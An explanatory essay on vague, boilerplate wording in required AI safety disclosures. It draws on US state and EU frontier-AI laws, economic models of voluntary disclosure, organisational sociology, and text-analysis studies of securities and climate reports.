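# Compliance theater and boilerplate in AI safety disclosures

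## Required AI safety disclosures and the ways they can be empty

In an AI safety disclosure, a company that builds or uses an AI system tells a regulator or the public what the system can do, what might go wrong and what the company does about it. Companies once published most of these disclosures by choice. Several US states and the European Union now require them, but a company can respond without telling readers much. For most of a year from July 2025, every crash narrative that Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator for its robotaxis appeared in the public record as the same one-line redaction notice. Every other operator of driverless cars filing under the same federal order described its crashes in detail, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

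Compliance theater is activity that satisfies a rule's form without serving its purpose. Much of it consists of boilerplate, standard wording that could appear unchanged in another company's report and so gives readers no information about this one. A statement is specific to the extent that it names facts, quantities, dates or conditions that somebody could check and find false. The hypothetical statement "We test our models rigorously before release and apply appropriate safeguards" could come from any developer and is too vague to prove false. A specific version would be "We will not release a model that scores 20% or higher on our virology test until two outside teams have each spent 200 hours attacking its safeguards." An auditor with the test logs could check whether the company kept that commitment.

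Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what its staff do. Boilerplate is a feature of the text, so either can occur without the other. A company can publish the virology sentence and then release the model after one team has spent an afternoon on it. Another can publish vague disclosures while its engineers test with great care. Reading the documents closely is enough to find boilerplate, but establishing theater also requires looking at what the company did.

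### Four failures

A disclosure duty can fail in four ways, and they need different remedies.

- Not filing: an employer in New York City screens applicants with an automated tool and posts no audit of it.
- Filing empty text: a developer writes that it "manages risk responsibly" and names no test, threshold or safeguard.
- Filing selectively: a developer reports the safety tests that came out well and leaves out the rest.
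- Filing in secret: a developer sends the State of California a summary of the dangers of models it uses in-house, and the public has no right to read it.

A company can avoid a fine for missing a deadline by filing on time, even if the filing contains no useful information. Requiring more detail doesn't help the public if that detail is kept confidential.

A failure to file is hard to detect when the duty to file depends on a number that only the company knows. California's and New York's laws on the most capable models apply to those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of training runs from outside, listed only three models above that threshold in May 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The true number may well be higher, and a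 reader who finds no filing for a model cannot tell whether the company broke the law or the model was exempt.

Selective filing is similarly hard to interpret. The 2025 AI Safety Index, published by the campaigning non-profit Future of Life Institute and cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. It is unclear whether the other four ran no such tests or ran them and withheld the results. If they ran none, they have a safety problem that better disclosure rules would reveal but not fix.

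Tesla's crash narratives are an example of secret filing, although they look like empty text. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a company that claims confidentiality must send the report separately to the agency's lawyers, so the regulator receives text that the public does not. Tesla chose to claim confidentiality for every narrative, but the stock phrase that appears in their place is NHTSA's standard mark for withheld text, given in its *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*.

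### Who must file what

The newest laws concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026) and distinguishes two classes of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

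California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk from their most capable models. The statute lists ten topics that the framework must address (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They include the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of the developer's internal use of its models. The law doesn't prescribe a method for any of these topics, but Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) stress in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that it does require developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

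Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model, which they can include in the system card, the longer safety report published at release. Large developers must summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report. Smaller developers only have to provide seven items: a web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. They could meet this requirement in half a page, without reporting any test results.

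New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when the governor signed an amendment that, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, moved it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws identical. But New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and large developers must register with a new New York office, DIGIT, whose portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT will also publish a yearly summary of the incident reports, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Illinois SB 315 has similar duties but adds independent compliance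 audits, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* identifies as the main difference from the other states' laws.

Europe's AI Act describes the duties of frontier developers in broad terms, and a Code of Practice that companies sign voluntarily gives the details. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

Two older disclosure rules are narrower. The federal crash-reporting order dates from 2021 and covers automated driving and more advanced driver-assistance systems. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools to test whether they select or score demographic groups at different rates.

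| Rule | Who files | What | To whom | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026: publications | Large frontier developers (framework); all frontier developers (transparency report) | Frontier AI framework; transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Own website | Yes, with permitted redactions |
| California SB 53: state filings | All frontier developers (incidents); large ones (summaries) | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk, by default every three months | Office of Emergency Services | No. Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly incident report from 2027 |
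| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027: publications | Same split as California | Framework; transparency report | Own website | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act: state filings | All frontier developers (incidents); large ones (the rest) | Incidents within 72 hours; quarterly internal-use risk summaries; registration and disclosure statement | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly public summary of incident reports |
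| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Framework; incidents, typically within 15 days; independent audit | Own website; the state | The framework, possibly with redactions |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force since August 2025 | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the European AI Office designates | Safety framework; model report; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | European AI Office | A redacted or summarised framework |
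| US crash-reporting order, third amendment, in force since June 2025 | Manufacturers and operators on NHTSA's list | Serious crashes within five days; lesser crashes of automated vehicles monthly | NHTSA | Yes, except three fields a company may claim as confidential |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies using automated hiring tools | Summary of a yearly independent bias audit | Own website | Yes, the summary |

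The three fields in the crash order are the version name of the driving system, whether the car was operating within the conditions its makers designed it for, and the narrative. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects on the grounds that the narrative can show researchers and the public how a crash occurred.

### The case for disclosure laws, and the suspicion

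SB 53 grew out of the debate over a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took a position they call "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

Developers know the most about what their models can do and how they fail, but the science of testing those models is immature. A legislature that wrote detailed safety rules now would partly be guessing, and early design choices are hard to undo, but waiting for proof leaves the public exposed. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe this as an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and present SB 53 as a way to ease it. The law lets developers choose their own methods but requires them to document those methods and report what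 they found, which gives government something to check and a basis for later rules. Careful firms should benefit too. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company has less to fear from lawsuits if its safety practices are public and independently verified, and more if its practices are suspect.

The California legislature concluded that it could not rely on AI developers to disclose all this voluntarily. In its findings for SB 53, it acknowledged that the major developers had published frameworks voluntarily but called some developers' reporting inconsistent and insufficient. The history of the tobacco and oil industries also suggests that voluntary disclosure is unreliable. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed doubt. According to figures that Bommasani and colleagues cite, ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future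 warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Litigation followed in both industries, but long after the information would have been most useful.

This is a strong case for making companies disclose. It is a weaker case for any particular form of disclosure, and the tobacco history shows why. The first US regulation of the industry, in 1966, put one line on every pack, to the effect that smoking may be hazardous to your health. The companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning. It was boilerplate by statute, the same on every brand, and Bommasani and colleagues blame it for inhibiting larger changes in smoking behaviour. They conclude that transparency alone is insufficient and that independent verification is necessary. (The agreement among the Carnegie writings and the California report counts for less than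 it seems to, since Scott Singer was a lead writer on all of them.)

The worry about the new laws is that they rely on trust without verification. California's legislature removed a third-party audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, and New York's did the same with RAISE. CSIS observes that the bills that became law are the modest ones that mirror existing industry practice; such laws might change very little. If a company must follow its own framework, it can also comply more easily by keeping the framework vague. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* argues that catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance, whereas SB 53 supplies "disclosure of intentions". The analysis scores the statute against principles that include deployment bans and shutdown powers, so a disclosure law was bound to score badly. It also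 assesses the text of the law rather than what companies have filed under it, so it doesn't show that the worry has come true.

There is some verification. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Infobae reports that New York has opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will help DIGIT review company frameworks. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The effect of these measures in practice will depend on whether the documents contain claims specific enough to check.

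### Why vague text does not prove bad faith

Some vague wording is honest, and may reflect the state of the science more than any wish to hide. A developer that can't yet measure whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen has nothing exact to report, and a precise threshold would give readers false confidence. It would still be better to state the uncertainty outright, because that is a specific disclosure that readers can check.

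Security is another reason to leave out details. A full description of how a company guards its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them, and details of which weapons-related questions a model answered well would help people misuse it. SB 53 therefore allows developers to make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit.

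Trade secrecy is the hardest excuse for redaction to judge, because almost any fact about a product has some value to a rival. Tesla argued that it would suffer financial harm if competitors could read its crash data, yet those competitors were publishing the same field. When Tesla released the narratives, Electrek, a persistent critic of the redactions, concluded that most of the crashes were not the driving system's fault. A blank field is therefore poor evidence of whether a company is hiding something damaging. NHTSA tells companies to tailor confidentiality claims narrowly. California's SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version, but the law's redaction clause does not assign anyone to do so.

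## Theories of why companies disclose vaguely

Companies may leave a field in a safety filing blank for many reasons, but in the simplest economic theory, a company does so only when it has the worst possible news. Economists call this result unraveling, because companies give up their silence one by one, starting with the safest.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a box of apples. The box holds between zero and 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. The seller can't lie, since buyers can count the apples afterwards for free, but may leave the label blank or write something true and vague, such as "at least six". Buyers reason that a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven" and charged more. They conclude that "at least six" means exactly six and that a blank label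 means an empty box. Knowing this, the seller does best to print the true number.

The same logic applies to companies whose safety quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100. If they all stay silent, readers assume each is average, at 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing its results. The average among the companies still silent falls to 25, so those above 25 publish too, and so on down to zero.

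In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who may report vaguely but never falsely. Buyers respond with what he calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. If AI developers were in this position, a law against lying would make disclosure laws unnecessary. Grossman drew that conclusion for products that sellers can describe at no cost, but he urged extreme caution about extending it, because the theorem fails once disclosure is costly.

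### The price of being specific

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a fixed cost of disclosure stops the unraveling partway. As *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises the result, managers publish only news good enough to be worth the cost, and the higher the cost, the better the news has to be.

Suppose that safety quality is uniform from 0 to 100, that a specific disclosure costs a company 15 points of value, and that readers value silent companies at their average. A company of quality t ends up with t − 15 if it discloses. If every company below t stays silent, the silent ones average t/2. The company at the cutoff is indifferent between the two:

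t − 15 = t/2, so t = 30.

Only companies with safety scores above 30 disclose them, and readers assume a score of 15 for every company that stays silent. A company at 29 is nearly twice as safe as readers think, but it would be worse off if it proved this.

Suppose a legislature requires every company to file a safety statement and the regulator accepts any wording. Vague text costs nothing to write, so companies below 30 file it. It gives readers no information, so they still value those companies at 15, even though the share of companies filing rises from 70 to 100 percent. If the regulator instead charges 10 points for vague text, the equation becomes t − 15 = t/2 − 10 and the cutoff falls from 30 to 10. A charge of 15 would bring it to zero.

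The cutoff is always twice the gap between the cost of specific text and the penalty for vague text, so a law that makes specific text more costly has the opposite effect to a penalty. SB 53 may do this by binding developers to their own frameworks. If that raised the cost from 15 to 20, with no penalty for vagueness, the cutoff would rise to 40. (The legal protection that Bommasani and colleagues expect for careful firms would lower the cost for them.)

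The 15-point cost of disclosure may not be real. Posting a document online costs almost nothing, and a developer that has run a test already has the result. Most of the cost would have to come from lawsuits or from what rivals and attackers learn.

The example also assumes that a company gains a full point of income for each point of safety that readers credit to it. If it gains only half a point through sales or the share price, the cutoff without a penalty doubles to 60. If it gains less than 0.3 of a point, no company discloses. This assumption seems to me the most doubtful one for catastrophic risk, because the victims of an engineered pandemic need not be the developer's customers.

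The regulator must also tell vague text from specific text. If it catches only half of the vague filings, the expected penalty is 5 and the cutoff is 20. The example also gives every company the same cost. If the safest companies have the most valuable secrets, some of them will stay silent, and readers who treat silence as a bad sign will misjudge them. Finally, the example holds quality fixed, so the penalty improves what readers know without making any model safer.

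### Doubt about what the company knows

Some managers withhold information even when releasing it would do them no harm. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why. The better-known one is that readers can't be sure the manager has the information.

In this version, scores still range from 0 to 100, but there is no longer a disclosure cost, and only three in four companies have tested their models. The rest cannot prove that they haven't. Tested companies now publish only if they score above 33. Half of the silent companies have no results and average 50, while the other half have poor results and average about 17. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent company at 33, and a tested company with a score of 25 gains by staying silent. If 96 percent of companies had tested, the cutoff would fall to 17.

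The AI Safety Index left readers unsure whether four of its seven firms had withheld test results or never run the tests. A rule requiring companies to list the tests they had run, even without the results, would make bad results much harder to hide, because readers could then treat a missing result as a bad one.

Companies can also hide things in long reports. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the salesman has many facts but the buyer can absorb only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. A developer that ran sixty evaluations and featured the best ten in its system card would be doing the same. Careful readers would assume the other fifty results were no better than the worst of the ten, but they would not learn what those results were. Grossman thought broad disclosure laws could make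 this worse. A seller who fears a lawsuit over any omission discloses an enormous amount, some of it irrelevant, and buyers can no longer use it to work out the quality of the product.

### Claims nobody can check

Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." Nobody can verify this, because "best" has no fixed meaning. Neither does "appropriate" in "We apply appropriate safeguards," so nobody can verify that claim either.

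Economists call costless, unverifiable claims cheap talk. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows some number and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only which band the number falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

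The bands get coarser as the two sides' interests diverge. In the standard example, each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rating the reader gives and the rating that side wants. A company that wants to look 5 points safer than it is can convey at most three bands, with boundaries near 13 and 47. If it wants to look 20 points safer, it can convey only whether it is above or below 10. At 25 points or more, readers can learn nothing from its statements. Readers would not believe a more exact claim, so the company gains nothing by making one.

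Fining companies for vagueness does little good here, since they could respond with exact-looking figures that nobody can confirm. Grossman's remedy for unverifiable quality was a warranty, in which the seller promises to pay if something observable goes wrong. For example, a lawyer who can't prove her skill can agree to a much lower fee if she loses. But a warranty against catastrophe is worth little if the developer could never pay the damages. Grossman was also surprised that sellers don't offer warranties more often, which suggests that warranties are less common in practice than his theory implies.

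Readers can partly check many claims with some effort. *Voluntary disclosures and information production by analysts* (Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan, 2008) models a manager whose statements analysts scrutinise. In the model, the manager discloses bad news only when it is precise enough, but releases good news in a less accurate form. If AI developers behave similarly, the vaguest sentences in a safety report will be the reassuring ones.

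### Empty paperwork that nobody planned

All of these models assume that someone knows, or might know, how safe the company is and chooses the words accordingly. Sociologists of organisations explain vague disclosure without that assumption.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. A firm without a safety department looks negligent, whatever its accident record. These structures often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the two separate, a practice called decoupling. Managers avoid inspecting the work closely and trust that staff are doing their jobs. Goals also become vague; for example, a hospital counts the patients it treats rather than those it cures.

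Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but did not clearly define compliance. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and personnel professionals promoted these as protection against lawsuits before the courts had accepted them as such. Judges later began to treat the procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and her colleagues found that judges' deference to such procedures grew between 1965 and 1999 in a sample of about a thousand federal opinions.

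Developers published frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 made them compulsory, which matches the first part of this path. The rest would follow if judges began to accept the existence of a framework as proof of care.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) gives a reason to doubt independent audits, which Illinois has added to its law. Auditors often lack the time or expertise to examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation arranges its records to suit them, and the audit reassures outsiders whether or not the work is good. Power called such audits rituals of verification. An auditor could confirm that an AI developer's risk committee met four times and kept minutes, but never rerun any of the developer's tests.

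A disclosure can become vague through a series of defensible edits, without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a developer's safety lead drafts the sentence "We will not release a model that scores 20% or higher on our virology test." A lawyer worries that the test may change and replaces the figure with "an unacceptable level". The security team removes the test's name so that nobody can train a model to beat it. A communications officer sees that two rivals write "robust evaluations" and borrows the phrase. The next year, a new employee copies the paragraph and updates the date, and a compliance officer confirms that the document covers all ten topics in the statute. The sentence now reads "We conduct robust evaluations and do not release models that pose an unacceptable level of risk." The engineers have never read the document, and they may be applying a stricter limit than the original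 draft or none at all.

A determined critic can call almost any document ceremonial, which weakens this account. Edelman's evidence also comes from employment law, and she acknowledged that symbolic structures can become substantive, for instance when the people hired to staff them take the job seriously.

### Predictions that data could contradict

The two accounts overlap, since the lawyer's caution in the virology story is also a disclosure cost, but they differ on whether vague wording depends on how safe the company is.

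If companies are withholding bad news, the safer ones should disclose more. A researcher could test this by running the same attacks on every developer's models and comparing the results with the number of checkable claims in each developer's documents. If the disclosures are symbolic, their specificity should depend on public visibility, choice of lawyers and industry habit. A clear link between measured safety and specificity among companies alike in those respects would count against the symbolic account, while the lack of any link would count against the withholding theories. If companies are withholding, the audience should matter too. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to be informed.

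Leaks, court orders and changes of policy sometimes make withheld text public. If companies withhold bad news, as in the cutoff example, where the silent companies average 15 and the disclosing ones 65, the released text should be clearly worse than what other companies published freely. Readers who reason as the models assume will have expected this, so their valuations should not change on average. If share prices consistently fell after such releases, readers must have been too trusting. If the secrecy was routine, the released text should be no worse than what others published. Tesla's crash narratives allow a small test of this, covering 17 crashes at one company.

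If companies write vaguely because of disclosure costs, penalties for vague text should work. In the example, a penalty of 10 makes companies with safety levels between 10 and 30 switch to specific text, so checkable claims should increase soon after the penalty takes effect, mainly among companies of below-average safety. In the cheap-talk model, a penalty helps only where somebody can verify the new claims. Edelman's and Power's work suggests that companies would respond with longer documents, new committees and new stock phrases that satisfy the regulator. Page counts can't show which explanation is right, because Grossman also expects legal risk to produce longer filings. A researcher would have to count checkable claims before and after the penalty, then compare some of them with what the company did.

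The accounts also make different predictions about whether companies' wording converges over time. If companies copy one another to look legitimate, their wording should grow more alike each year, especially among those that share law firms or consultants, even when their models and safety records differ. The withholding models predict the opposite as testing improves. In Verrecchia's later work, which Richardson also summarises, firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information harms them more. Better tests should therefore lead to more specific filings, which would differ wherever companies' results do. A statutory list of topics will make the headings match under either account, so the comparison has to use the text beneath them.

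## Text analyses of securities, climate and modern-slavery reports

Accounting scholars have developed several ways to count copied wording, which can be used to test whether companies' filings are growing more alike. They were able to do so because securities law gave them a large supply of text. Listed US companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and since 2005 it has had to describe the main risks to the business. The SEC told companies to avoid risk factors that could apply to any firm, and later wrote to many that had ignored the advice. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) describes one such letter, in which an SEC accountant told Eagle Materials, a building-materials supplier, that its warning about pension assets was "too broad and generic".

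### How researchers measure boilerplate

The most direct method is to look for phrases that many reports share. *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting* (Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2014) applied it to 87,608 English-language annual reports from non-US companies in 42 countries, for the years 1998 to 2011. It marked a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase found in at least 60 percent of reports from the same country. It ignored phrases found in more than 80 percent of reports, since those were mostly ordinary English, such as "as a result of", or wording that regulators require. A report's score is the percentage of its words that fall in marked sentences.

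Hope and colleagues measured specificity rather than boilerplate, using a program that counts names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divides the total by the number of words.

Take two invented sentences, each 16 words long:

- "A failure by one of our suppliers could have a material adverse effect on our business."
- "A fire at Norvane's Osaka plant on 3 March 2025 cut our chip supply by 40%."

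The supplier sentence contains no named items, so its specificity is zero. The fire sentence contains four in 16 words (an organisation, a place, a date and a percentage), or 250 per 1,000 words. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) reports a median of about 51 per 1,000 words for US annual reports.

If 70 percent of reports in the country contain the run "a material adverse effect" and no other run in either sentence is common, all 16 words of the supplier sentence count as boilerplate. A report consisting of just these two sentences then has a boilerplate score of 50 percent. If 85 percent of reports contained the run, the program would ignore it as too common and the score would be zero.

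Dyer and colleagues define boilerplate slightly differently, as sentences containing a four-word phrase that at least 75 percent of firms use in the same year, with no upper limit. Under their rule, the two-sentence report scores zero when 70 percent of reports share the phrase and 50 percent when 85 percent do, the reverse of the earlier result. This difference may largely explain why boilerplate made up about 29 percent of the median US report in their study but only 7 percent of the median report in the international one. A boilerplate percentage means little on its own but is useful for comparing companies or years within one study.

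Counting names and numbers also fails to measure whether a statement can be checked. "On 3 March 2025 our board met in San Francisco and reaffirmed its commitment to safety" scores 125 per 1,000 words, more than twice the median US report, but gives readers almost nothing to check. "We will not release any model that helps a novice grow a dangerous virus" scores zero, although an outside tester could show that the developer had broken the promise.

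Hope and colleagues checked their program's specificity scores by asking accounting students to rate 95 risk sections for specificity. The 94 ratings that came back had a correlation of 0.51 with the program's scores, which means the scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings. The program is good enough for finding patterns across thousands of reports, but too rough to show which of two companies wrote the more specific report.

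### Longer and vaguer annual reports

Dyer and colleagues ran these measures on 75,991 annual reports that US companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The number of words in boilerplate sentences grew faster, roughly tripling. The number of words in sentences that repeated an eight-word phrase from the company's previous report also grew faster than the reports.

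Specificity fell almost every year. Adjusted for company size, debt, losses, industry and other traits, the decline was 0.74 named items per 1,000 words a year. Over 17 years that comes to about 12.5 items, or about a quarter of the median of 51.

They then used a program that sorts text into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. Three of the 150 topics it found accounted for virtually all the growth in length: the estimated value of assets, the company's internal controls against accounting errors, and risk factors. The amount of text on each of these topics jumped in the year a new rule on it took effect. Lawsuits, globalisation and the growing complexity of business, which practitioners had often blamed, explained little of the trend.

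Companies also wrote more on these three topics when the topics hardly applied to them, and what they wrote was then especially high in boilerplate. The tendency was weaker for asset values, where companies seem to have used their freedom to leave out immaterial items. A rule that makes every company discuss a subject will apparently get stock phrases from the companies with nothing to report. (Dyer and colleagues describe their results as descriptive, and Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in so broad a study.)

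New rules don't always have this effect. In 2005 many countries made listed companies adopt International Financial Reporting Standards, a common set of accounting rules. Lang and Stice-Lawrence compared companies that had to switch with companies that did not. Reports from the switching companies grew longer, but their share of boilerplate fell relative to the others. The extra text covered topics such as financial instruments, pay and accounting policies. The SEC's risk-factor rule may have produced so much vaguer text because it required only a description in words, but neither study tested that explanation.

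Companies have a legal reason to write standard warnings. A 1995 US law protects them from some lawsuits over failed forecasts if they gave investors "meaningful cautionary language". Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that the compulsory risk section may count as such language. Courts and SEC reviewers also seem less likely to find fault with long, standardised risk sections than with short, specific ones, so lawyers may have good reason to add phrases from other companies' reports.

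Risk sections still carry some information. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014), by Campbell and colleagues, found that companies facing more risk disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. A company with heavy debts, for instance, wrote more about debt. The study supports the SEC's decision to require the section. However, it measured how much companies wrote about each risk, and a company can write a page about its debts without giving a figure.

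Hope and colleagues examined whether specific wording helps readers. In reports filed from 2006 to 2011, more specific risk sections were associated with larger share-price moves, up or down, in the three days around filing. They also compared companies' 2006 specificity scores with their share prices in 2001–2004, before companies had to include risk sections, and found no link. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects companies with more volatile shares writing more specifically.

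They also studied analysts at Morgan Stanley, who since 2007 have had to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation alongside their central one. A wide gap should mean that the price could end up far from the central estimate. This held only for companies with specific risk sections. The analysts apparently could not judge the risk of a company that described it vaguely.

Two of their results fit the disclosure-cost theory. Companies that spent heavily on research, and so presumably had more secrets to protect, wrote less specific risk sections. Specific wording moved share prices only among companies that spent little on research. Leading AI developers are among the most research-intensive companies, so this evidence suggests that they will write vaguely, and it doesn't establish that investors would respond if they wrote more specifically.

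Specific wording can also mislead about the size of a risk. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which details about a risk's causes made people more willing to invest, because the risk felt knowable, while details about its consequences made them less willing. A company could therefore reassure readers by being exact about how an accident might start and vague about how many people it would hurt, and an overall specificity score would not detect this.

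### The information in small edits

Baxter International, a US maker of medical products, had for years filed annual reports that changed little from year to year. In the report it filed on 23 February 2010, Baxter revised a sentence about possible further charges for its Colleague infusion pump to warn of "substantial" charges and significant write-downs. Mentions of the pump rose by 182 percent and those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by 71 percent. The share price hardly moved for two months. In late April the *New York Times* reported that the FDA was tightening its rules on pumps, and in early May that Baxter would recall the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20 percent around the time of those articles.

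In *Lazy Prices* (2018), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen tested whether this happens generally. They compared each annual and quarterly report that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's report from a year earlier.

One of their four measures, cosine similarity, compares the word counts of two documents and scores the overlap from zero to one. "We expect demand to increase" scores 0.91 against the same sentence with "worldwide" added, and 0.40 against "We expect weakness in sales". The measure does not account for meaning, so "The safeguards are adequate" and "The safeguards are not adequate" score 0.89 because they differ by one word in five. The other measures count the share of distinct words two texts have in common, the smallest number of edits needed to turn one into the other, and the changes a word processor would highlight.

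Each month, Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by how much their latest report had changed. They calculated the return on buying shares in the companies whose reports had changed least and betting against those whose reports had changed most, holding each position for three months. The return was 0.34 to 0.58 percent a month higher than standard risk models predict, or up to about 7 percent a year. The gains continued for up to 18 months and did not reverse, which suggests that the edits contained real news.

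The paper is better known for a larger figure, 1.88 percent a month (over 22 percent a year), which applies only to changes in the risk-factor section and is statistically less secure than the main result. Even so, edits predicted the most in the section that critics most often dismiss as boilerplate.

The edits also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies. About 86 percent of them had a negative tone. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because shareholders mostly sue companies for hiding bad news, so companies take care to mention it. The positive edits predicted higher returns.

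Share prices did not react, on average, when the edited reports came out. An earlier study by Brown and Tucker had found that the reaction was fading and took this to mean that changes in the text were becoming less useful. Cohen and colleagues argue instead that investors were failing to compare the two years' reports. Using the SEC's download records, they found that the later price drift was smaller where more people had downloaded both reports.

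A report that is mostly copied can therefore still be informative, because the few changes stand out. Requiring companies to rewrite their reports every year to avoid boilerplate could make those changes harder to find. The data end in 2014, and investors with better software may since have started looking for the changes, which would weaken the trading strategy without making the changes less informative.

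### Vague commitments in climate reports

Counting phrases can't distinguish a promise from a description, so climate researchers have trained language models to do it. The best-known is ClimateBERT, which was trained first on a large collection of climate-related text and then on hand-labelled paragraphs.

*Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, a 2022 paper by Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and a colleague, studied more than 800 companies that publicly supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. This international body had drawn up voluntary recommendations for reporting on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Companies wrote mainly about governance and risk management, which are the easiest topics to cover without committing to anything. A company can describe which committee oversees climate risk, for example, without estimating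 what a carbon tax would cost it. The study concluded that support for the task force was mostly cheap talk and called for compulsory disclosure.

A simple boilerplate count would miss this form of selective filing. A company could describe its climate committee in original, specific prose, naming every member, and still omit its emissions targets.

A later study by the same group, published in 2024, covered more than 14,000 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World share index. The model picked out paragraphs about climate, identified those that contained a commitment, and judged whether each commitment was specific. The cheap-talk score is the share of commitment paragraphs that are not specific.

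Companies that supported the task force had higher cheap-talk scores than others, while companies whose investors pressed them directly on climate had lower ones. Higher scores also went with faster growth in emissions and more bad press. This is one of the more useful text studies because it compares the wording with something outside the document, the company's emissions. The link with emissions is a correlation, and many published emissions figures are companies' own estimates. Still, it fits the theory that companies use vague words to hide poor performance, and the purely symbolic account would not predict it.

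Voluntary supporters write more vaguely, and the same may be true in AI, where developers also signed safety commitments before any law required them. Signing is therefore weak evidence that a developer's disclosures will be precise.

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive has since required the first group of large companies to report for the 2024 financial year under detailed common standards and to have their reports checked externally. The EU then scaled back the requirements before most companies had filed. In April 2025 it postponed reporting by two years for the companies due to report next. In December 2025 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. That same month EFRAG, which drafts the standards, proposed cutting the number of compulsory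 data points by 61 percent.

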